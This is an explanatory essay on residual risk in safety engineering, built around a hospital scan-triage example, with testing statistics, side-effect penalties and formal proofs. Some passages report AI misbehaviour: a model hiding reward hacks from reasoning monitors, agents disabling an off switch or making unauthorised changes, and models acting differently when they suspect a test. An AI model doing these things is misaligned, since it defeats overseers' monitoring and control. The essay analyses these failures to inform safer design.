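### Known and unknown hazards

Car manufacturers face the same difficulty with automated driving. In 2022, ISO published ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that a vehicle can cause when nothing is broken, either because its sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A typical case is a car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults.

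ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The same sorting works for scenarios in a hospital, such as a new scanner that produces darker images.

| | Known to the provider | Unknown to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | A hospital has reported that the software ranks darker images badly | Another hospital has the same scanner, and nobody has noticed yet that the software ranks its images badly |
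| **Not hazardous** | The provider has tested a scanner and the software ranks its images well | A hospital buys a scanner the provider has never seen, and the software happens to cope |

The developer has to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For known ones, they can improve the system or restrict its use. They first have to find the unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and trials in varied conditions, and can then address them in the same way.

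When the first hospital reports the darker images, the provider's list of known hazards gets longer, although no patient is in more danger than the day before. A manager who judges engineers by the length of that list therefore discourages them from looking for hazards. Developers cannot count unknown hazards directly, so they have to estimate the number from tests, and the statistics of testing limit how much an estimate can establish.

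Searching for hazards by trial can itself do harm, particularly with AI agents that send emails or delete files. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, a 2024 system that avoids this harm by replacing the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, researchers discover the hazard without losing any real files, but they can only find hazards that the imitation reproduces.

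### Design first, then guards, then instructions

When a provider finds an unacceptable risk, it has to choose a measure to reduce it. ISO/IEC prescribes a fixed order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users.

The measures are ranked in this order because of how each kind fails. Protection built into the design is likely to keep working, but even well-designed guards can break or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. For example, a saw blade too small to cut off a finger protects everybody, a blade cover protects people only until somebody removes it, and a warning label protects only those who read and obey it.

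Giving an AI system a narrower task or fewer permissions limits harm in the way a smaller blade does. The provider could limit the software to head scans from scanners it has tested. It could also move any scan still unread after an hour to the top of the queue, whatever rank the software gave it. The software could still make a mistake, but the mistake could no longer leave a patient waiting all night. Similarly, an agent that researches medical spending can't enter a Medicare portal, whatever it tries, if it can use only a downloaded copy of published statistics.

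Restricting permissions often makes a system less useful. An agent that can't open websites or change files is safer, but few people would pay for it. Developers of general-purpose agents therefore rely more on guards.

An AI system can have at least three kinds of safeguard. A fallback switches to a simpler method when something goes wrong. For example, if the software stops, scans are read in order of arrival. With abstention, the software gives no answer on cases it can't handle reliably. With human review, a person checks the output before it takes effect. If the hospital's software abstained on 5% of its 20,000 scans a year and sent them straight to a radiologist, those 1,000 scans would take about 50 hours to read at three minutes each.

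A safeguard is weak if the failure it guards against can also disable it. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. The hospital would make a similar mistake if the software abstained only when its own confidence was low, because software that misreads darker images may also be confident about them. A check of the scanner's model number doesn't depend on the software's confidence.

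Agents also have to be taught to abstain. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes training agents on labelled mistakes. In tests where a request could refer to more than one contact, no version of the agents learned to ask which person the user meant. Earlier work had also found that agents need examples of good clarifying questions. Showing an agent what not to do may not teach it what a person would want it to do instead.

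Instructions to users come last among the ways to reduce risk, and a fatal crash shows why. In May 2016, Joshua Brown was killed in Florida when a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting failed to brake for a truck crossing the road. Tesla stressed afterwards that drivers had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. But as Dobbe recounts, American crash investigators found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's warnings. They also found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and could not do so. Dobbe concludes that Tesla needed to change the design, either by making predictable scenarios such as a crossing truck detectable or by confining the system to places where its errors couldn't create a hazard.

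The hospital still needs instructions and training, because staff can't tell from the screen which scanners the provider has tested. ISO/IEC gives users a role in reducing risk but does not allow instructions to replace a design change or a guard.

Training an AI model is hard to place in this order. It changes the design, so it can count as inherently safe design under Guide 51's definition. However, Dobbe points out that optimising a model makes unsafe outputs less likely but never rules them out. A trained tendency may disappear in a situation unlike the training, whereas withholding a permission limits the model whatever it does. I would therefore trust training less than its place at the top of the order suggests.

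### Penalising side effects

Some researchers have tried to train agents to avoid side effects in general, so that nobody has to list every vase in the room. They work in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from that reward:

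total reward = task reward − β × d

Here *d* measures how far the agent has changed the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that counts. For *d* they proposed relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach possible states of the world:

d = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state *s*, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. In a predictable world, the simplest version of R is 1 if the agent can reach *s* from *x* and 0 if it can't.

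Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room containing one vase, which is either intact or broken, giving four possible states. If the robot stands still, it can reach all four. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. If it walks around the vase, *d* is 0. With β set to 10, breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 5 points, which is more than the robot gains by saving a couple of steps.

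A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The agent will still break them if the reward for the omelette is high enough. Their penalty also depends on how much the agent destroys. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

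Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent can be penalised for changes it didn't cause. In one experiment, a simple grid world contained a sushi dish on a conveyor belt, with a hungry person waiting at the end. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1, mostly leaving the sushi alone. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and the starting baseline scored 0. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, the penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

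The researchers then compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This solved the sushi problem but introduced another, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. When an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, some versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

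Their solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and to project both courses forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both problems. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. The agent therefore isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

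The researchers also chose β using information that a real developer wouldn't have. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer truly wanted. Outside a toy world, a developer who had such a measure could train on it directly. The exact calculation also becomes unmanageable beyond grid worlds, because it involves the reachability of every state from every other. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) similarly argues that these methods require an agent's surroundings to be observable, whereas advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe in full.

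Researchers also disagree about whether to penalise every change or only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the step-by-step baseline and penalises only negative effects. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised only losses, using the baseline in which the agent never acts, their agents disabled an off switch. Agents penalised for any change, including gains, left the switch alone. However, penalising every change can discourage an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

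A close relative of relative reachability, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt it to language models. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score each action the agent proposes and compare it with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The further an action's scores are from those of the default, the larger its penalty. After each action, the method adjusts the weight of the penalty, λ:

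new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was undesirable and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of undesirable actions the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 1, a bad action raises λ by 0.95 and a good one lowers it by 0.05. It takes 19 good actions to cancel one bad one, so the long-run rate settles at no more than one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that this holds even when the sequence of situations is adversarial. In their experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave on programming tasks, and the rate of violations closely matched the target.

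This is real progress on choosing the strength of the penalty, but the proof depends on two conditions. Someone has to observe the loss after each action, so damage that nobody notices isn't counted. The cautious default also has to be safe, which is the same problem as in the winding road example. Even when both conditions hold, a limit on the average rate doesn't protect against one disastrous action among the permitted 5%.

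A penalty that is too strong can make an agent useless. *RLVP* (2026), which sets out rules for designing penalties that a program can check, calls this the inaction trap. Agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the task completed nothing in any training run. The paper recommends penalising agents only for what they do, not for what they leave undone, and also giving them credit for following the rules.

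Side effects are still common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed anything the user hadn't authorised. They did so in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous requests led to unauthorised changes most often, but even clear requests with a trap in the setup did so 8.4% of the time on average. A developer who measured only task completion would have recorded many of the runs with unauthorised changes as successes.

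The benchmark takes a more practical approach than relative reachability by comparing the agent's changes with a specification of what the user has authorised. Someone has to write that specification for each task, which is work the general penalties were meant to avoid. I think this approach is still better for an office assistant or a hospital queue, because the people involved usually know what they have permitted and can't realistically list every possible state of the world.

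### When a measure moves or hides the risk

A safety measure can work as designed and still leave people no safer, because it can add one risk while reducing another. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in flight, so engineers programmed the software to block them until it detected weight on the wheels and wheels spinning fast enough. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels slid over the water and these conditions weren't met. The software kept the reversers blocked, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit a small hill.

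The hospital's one-hour rule could have a similar effect. On a busy night, most scans in the queue may be more than an hour old. A new scan showing a brain bleed would then wait behind forty scans of wrists and ankles, and the hospital would be back to reading scans in order of arrival. The provider could have radiologists alternate between the oldest scans and the most urgent ones, but it would have to test that rule on a busy night too.

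Hidden risk is harder to deal with because the usual warning signs look better. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacks, which are shortcuts such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess. Google estimated the effect of letting training act directly on that reasoning by analysing an existing training run in which it had.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

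Suppose the 26% rise means that for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it took silently would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned openly fell from about 89 to about 80. Someone monitoring the model through its written reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and someone counting suspicious words would have seen a dramatic one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

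The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the wording stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change in wording.

People respond to pressure in much the same way. If the hospital disciplined staff whenever they reported a misranked scan, they would soon report fewer of them, even though the number of misranked scans hadn't fallen. To check whether a measure has worked, an engineer therefore needs evidence from a source that the measure doesn't directly affect.

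A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so each month the provider can compare the software's rankings with what the radiologists found and how long each urgent patient waited, whether or not anybody complained. It should do this separately for each scanner, so that the hospital-wide average doesn't hide a dozen bad rankings from one new machine.

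## What testing can show about the risk that remains

The monthly comparison with the radiologists' findings can begin only once patients depend on the software. Before release, the provider has little evidence beyond its own test, in which the software flagged all 300 urgent scans. Software that misses one urgent scan in every 500 would still flag all 300 in such a test more than half the time, so the result does not establish a miss rate of zero.

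### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the software misses an urgent scan. It catches any one scan with probability 1 − p, and it catches *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the scans are independent and *p* is the same for each. To find out how bad the software could be, the provider looks for the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

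(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The upper limit is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 scans the limit is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean two missed patients a year among the hospital's 200 urgent cases. Software with a failure rate exactly at the limit would fail three times on average during the test, so a test with no failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower.

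Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. A series of about 25 patients with no such outcome can't rule out a 12% risk of death or amputation, and hardly anyone would accept that risk to have their appendix out.

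The 95% means that if the miss rate were 1% or higher, a test like this would come out clean at most about one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 1%. To work out that chance for this particular software, the provider also needs some belief about the software from before the test.

A single miss among the 300 scans would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%. If the engineers then corrected the software and reran the same 300 scans, a clean result would be much weaker evidence, because they would have adjusted the software to the scan it missed. The provider also has to test ordinary scans, because a program that flagged every scan as urgent would catch all 300 urgent ones but be useless for ordering a queue.

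### From a miss rate to a year of patients

The same reasoning gives the chance that something goes wrong in use. If the software catches all *n* urgent scans with probability (1 − p)^n, then

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one miss among 200 urgent scans is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Even at 0.1% it is about 18%.

| True miss rate | Chance of a clean test on 300 urgent scans | Average misses in a year (200 urgent scans) | Chance of at least one miss in the year |
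|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 2 | 87% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 4 | 98% |

The provider doesn't know which row describes its software. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and a bigger test would reduce it. But even if the provider knew that the rate was exactly 0.1%, it couldn't know whether the software would miss somebody next year. That uncertainty is due to chance, and only better software or a better safeguard can reduce it, not further testing.

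To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the provider would need 3,000 urgent scans without a miss, as many as this hospital sees in fifteen years.

### Counting miles

Road deaths are much rarer than urgent scans. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) solved the same equation for *n* and found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

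They also asked two harder questions, because no real fleet will avoid failures forever. All the answers are at 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
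| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The numbers in the last two rows are large because researchers can't measure how often failures happen until the fleet has had enough of them. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to wait for about 96 deaths, which would take longer with safer cars.

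Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Their arithmetic still holds, but Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since collected the miles by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026).

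Waymo's mileage is almost exactly 275 million, but this doesn't show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Those miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's published comparisons combine deaths with serious injuries. The human rate of 1.09 also covers every kind of American road and includes motorcyclists, while Waymo's cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers on those roads cause deaths at only half that rate, a fleet must drive twice as far without a death to show that it matches them.

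*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, about a fifth of the company's total, with a benchmark for human drivers built from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to the summary in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

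Over 56.7 million miles, drivers with the national average record would be involved in about 0.6 deaths, and would have a 54% chance of none. So even a perfect record over that distance would be very weak evidence about the death rate. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be almost five times the human one.

Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities and years, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a 68% lower crash rate for Waymo. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.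 The 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes (Carrier Management, 2026), but that is more than enough to distinguish Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles from the human drivers' 4.06.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. They still had 90% fewer than people driving the latest models with modern driver assistance, so the difference is not just due to older cars.

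The evidence on injuries is therefore strong. Fewer deaths are also likely, since a car that rarely injures anyone seriously is in fewer crashes that could kill. But this is an inference from injury crashes to fatal ones. A rare software fault that appeared only at high speed could make the few remaining crashes much deadlier without noticeably changing the number of injuries.

Even serious injuries are too rare to measure reliably in a small sample. Waymo (2026) estimated that typical drivers covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. At that rate, they would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes.

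### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers aim for failure rates far below those of any driver. A common requirement for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years at that rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

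Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with an assumed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a single failure with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

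Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how much a person should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, they derived

chance of surviving a further time *t* = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time it has already run without failing. If *t* equals t₀, the chance is one half. After 1,000 hours of perfect operation, it's an even bet whether the software will last another 1,000. To expect a billion hours on the same terms, an engineer would have to watch it for a billion hours.

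Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that when testing of a command and control system had revealed 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average interval between failures achieved by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average interval. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

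Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that gets few inputs in use and can process each one quickly. Such software can be tested much faster than it will be used. By their calculation, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that handles an input a month needs only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. The hospital's software fits this exception, since a computer could process a year's 20,000 scans in an afternoon. But radiologists have to establish the right answer for each scan used in testing, so the provider will run out of checked urgent scans long before it runs out of computer time.

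Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should still measure software reliability where they can, because otherwise they may miss chances to reduce risk. He shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case.

The practical solution is to design systems that don't need near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure, which is a lot of work but feasible. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection.

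Multiplying the failure rates of two programs, though, gives the chance that both fail only if their errors are independent. Suppose the provider adds a second program, and each misses 1% of urgent scans. If their errors were independent, one urgent scan in 10,000 would be missed by both. But some bleeds are harder to see than others. If 10% of urgent scans are hard, and each program misses a tenth of those and none of the rest, each still misses 1% overall, but one in 1,000 is missed by both. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments with conventional software in which separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

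### What goes wrong with AI

All these formulas depend on the trials being independent and on the chance of failure staying the same. With AI, both conditions often fail.

The cases in a test set may not be independent of each other. If the provider's 300 urgent scans came from only 30 patients, with ten similar images each, the software might get all ten of a patient's images right or all ten wrong. In the worst case, the test counts as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. The results are also weaker evidence if some of the scans were in the training data, since the software may have learned those images.

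A test can also differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so testers need a statistically representative sample of the inputs it will receive there. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's urgent scans come from the new scanner with the darker images, and the software misses 10% of those. Even if it catches all the others, its overall miss rate is 2%, twice the limit that the provider calculated. In the IIHS comparison, crashes fell by 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, so an insurer who relied on the Phoenix figure would have greatly overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

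A general-purpose language model has no single defined use, so it's hard even to say what a representative sample would be. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that without agreed right answers to test against, developers often have to argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever certified those.

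The model may also change after testing. Many companies build their products on a model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues note that it can be updated outside the product owner's control. If the hospital's software depended on such a model and the model was updated in March, the provider's 300 clean results would be for a version no longer in use. Some of that evidence probably still applies if the change is small, but there is no accepted way to estimate how much. Waymo's total has the same limitation, because the company kept developing its software while the cars drove those miles.

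A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Before 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it to, since test scenarios often look artificial.

Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 300 test runs but suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other 12 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't. Twelve clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 22% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

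Recognising a likely test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, so the true limit could be much closer to 1%, but nobody can tell from the clean runs alone. Ten times as many runs of the same kind would narrow the calculated range without testing the assumption that the model behaves the same way in ordinary work. Developers would learn more from tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or from monitoring the ordinary work itself.

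### Evidence from outside the test

A provider usually knows something about its software before testing it, and can combine that knowledge with the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe a simple way to do this. Suppose the evidence from before the test is worth *a* failures in *b* trials. After a test with *x* failures in *n* trials,

expected failure rate = (a + x) / (b + n)

If an earlier version of the hospital software missed 2 of 1,000 urgent scans, the provider might start by expecting a miss rate of 0.2%. The test on 300 scans, which found no misses, lowers that estimate to 2/1,300, or about 0.15%. The 95% upper limit is about 0.4%, compared with 1% from the test alone.

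Nearly all of the improvement comes from the older version's record, which the provider can use only if the new version is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They were also sceptical of arguments that rely on a good development process. If a company has used a method on ten projects and all ten succeeded, someone who started with no opinion should still give the eleventh a one in twelve chance of failing.

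*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using prior evidence because "it is better to be candid than conservative". A deliberately pessimistic estimate can lead to bad decisions, for instance if a hospital keeps a dangerous old queue because it has assumed the worst about the new software. That is good advice for a hospital making its own decision, but a regulator has more reason to be wary of prior evidence, because the company selling the software usually supplies it.

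Mathematical proof can cover cases that no test includes. An engineer could prove that the queue program always moves a scan to the top after an hour, however many scans arrive and in whatever order. Littlewood and Strigini accept the value of such proofs but point out that a proof may contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Software that checks proofs has made the first problem much smaller. The second is severe for AI, because nobody can write a formal description of what every brain bleed looks like in a scan, so the engineer cannot prove that the software will recognise a patient who has one.

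The remaining option is to watch the software in use. The provider can begin without exposing patients to the software's mistakes by having it rank scans in the background while radiologists keep reading them in their usual order. Ten hospitals doing this for a year would supply about 2,000 urgent scans from real scanners and patients. If the software missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to 0.15%. Staff would have to leave the software unchanged for the year, because otherwise some of the results would come from an older version.

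Background trials can't show how people will behave once they rely on the rankings, so monitoring has to continue after release. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot studies for driverless cars, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Monitoring works best if the provider decides beforehand which results would change its mind. Suppose it has told the hospital that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. If that is true, the chance of two or more misses among 200 urgent scans is less than 2%, so a second miss within the year should be enough for the provider to withdraw the claim and look for a cause.

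## Whether residual risk can be zero

If the software ranked 2,000 urgent scans in the background without a miss, the hospital's managers might ask why the provider still won't promise that it will never miss one. A promise of zero risk can mean at least four different things.

| Claim | What the provider would be promising |
|---|---|
| Zero risk from one hazard | The software cannot injure a patient in this particular way |
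| Zero overall risk | The software cannot injure anyone in any way |
| Proof of zero risk | The provider has shown that the software cannot injure anyone |
| Zero as a goal | The provider will keep improving the software until it injures nobody |

Engineers can sometimes eliminate the risk from one hazard, but almost no useful system can be entirely free of risk. Proving that a system has zero risk would be even harder than achieving it. Zero risk can still be a sensible goal.

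### Removing one hazard

Suppose the provider considers connecting its software to the pumps that give patients blood thinners, so that the software can adjust the dose as soon as it detects a clot. A wrong reading could then cause an overdose. If the provider leaves out the connection, the risk of the software causing an overdose by adjusting a pump is zero, because it can't control the pumps, however badly it misreads a scan. Guide 51 calls this inherently safe design.

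A nurse now has to adjust the pump by hand, and may type 50 instead of 5 or get to the patient an hour late. The hospital should therefore compare a software-controlled pump with one controlled by a busy nurse.

The risk also stays at zero only while the design stays the same. If a contractor later links the two systems to save staff some typing, the hazard comes back.

### The argument against zero overall risk

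A provider might hope to remove every hazard in this way until none is left. The usual argument that this can't be done has four premises:

1. Every useful system has hazards.
2. Nobody can list all of them.
3. Measures against hazards can fail.
4. The evidence that a system is safe is always finite.

Residual risk is greater than zero if a system has hazards and the measures against them can fail. An incomplete list of hazards or finite evidence only prevents anyone from proving that the risk is zero, which in principle it could still be.

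ISO/IEC Guide 51 asserts without proof that "All products and systems include hazards and, therefore, some level of residual risk." The presence of hazards doesn't by itself imply residual risk, because the Guide also allows designers to eliminate hazards. The conclusion follows only if at least one hazard always remains.

A better argument for this premise is that a useful system changes what people do, so it can also lead them to do something worse. The hospital's software is useful only because it changes the order in which radiologists read scans, so it can also move the wrong scan up. This generalisation is strong but not logically necessary. A screensaver, for example, seems unlikely to injure anyone, although a flashing one could trigger an epileptic seizure.

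Not building a system reduces its own risk to zero, but it can leave people with a greater risk from whatever the system would have replaced. In the earlier example, patients need somebody to read their scans whether or not the provider adopts the software. The old queue injured three patients a year and the software would injure one, so rejecting the software leaves two more patients injured every year than using it would. The provider can't use this argument to justify the risk of a product that replaces nothing, such as a gadget that nobody needed, because without the gadget people would avoid that risk.

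The premise that nobody can list every hazard is weakest for small, closed devices. An engineer can check every state of a simple electronic lock, but not everything that people might do with the door. The hospital's hazards are harder to list because many come from combinations, such as software that ranks quickly and a scanner that sends images in batches. There is also no test for whether a list is complete, because a team that can't think of another hazard may have found them all or may just be tired.

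Designers don't always need the list, however. If the provider leaves out the connection to the pump, the software can't cause an overdose through it, even from an error nobody had imagined.

Guards and instructions can fail, so adding more of them never brings the risk to zero. If two independent guards each fail once in 1,000 times, both fail once in a million times. A third such guard reduces this to once in a billion. Removing a hazard, such as a cable, by contrast eliminates the risk of it malfunctioning.

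The strongest version of the argument is that some hazards are inseparable from what makes a system useful, so engineers can only guard against them, and safeguards can fail. On this argument, the risk can't be zero, but it can be arbitrarily small, such as one in a trillion.

Testing cannot prove that residual risk is zero, because the number of tests is always finite. By the rule of three, even three million trials without a failure leave a 95% upper confidence limit of one in a million on the probability of failure. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, so it might seem to avoid this limitation.

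### What a formal proof establishes

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical description of a system and of a property it should have, then prove that the system always has the property. They could do this for the hospital's one-hour rule.

Now suppose the program uses local time, and a scan arrives at 1.30 on the autumn night when the clocks go back from two to one. An hour later the clock shows 1.30 again, and the program calculates a waiting time of zero. The patient could wait two hours before the rule takes effect. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the clock only moves forward.

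The residual risk has moved into the assumptions. If they are all true, the failure that the proof rules out can't happen, so

probability of that failure ≤ probability that at least one assumption is false

If a proof that a failure can't happen rests on five assumptions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false during a year, the probability of that failure during the year is at most 0.5%. The proof is still valuable because the engineers know which five assumptions to check. It doesn't cover other failures, such as a radiologist misreading the scan at the top of the queue.

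Experience with verified software supports both the value of proof and the worry about assumptions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler whose core its developers had verified. They found no wrong translations in the version then under development, but found some in every other compiler they tested.

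*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

For a trained image classifier, engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that altering the pixels of one particular scan by less than a set amount cannot change how the software ranks it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, pointed out that early methods of this kind considered only the training images, and that the robustness often failed to carry over reliably to new ones. Such a proof also doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because a program that wrongly ranks every scan low would never change its ranking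 when pixels are altered.

### Whether every classifier can be fooled

Other theorems showing that certain errors are unavoidable also rest on assumptions. Shafahi and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. For example, an attacker might change a scan too subtly for a radiologist to notice, but enough that the software misses a bleed.

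Their argument is geometric. Mathematicians can treat an image with 10,000 pixels as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, with one coordinate for the brightness of each pixel. If someone paints half the surface of an ordinary ball, then extends the paint by a tenth of the ball's radius, it covers about 55% of the surface. On a ball in 1,001 dimensions, the same extension would cover at least 99.6%. So if a classifier labels at most half of such a surface "urgent", almost every urgent point is within a tenth of the radius of a point with the other label.

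Images fill a cube instead of the surface of a ball, because each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the cube. In the form that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) builds on, it is

chance that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example ≥ 1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

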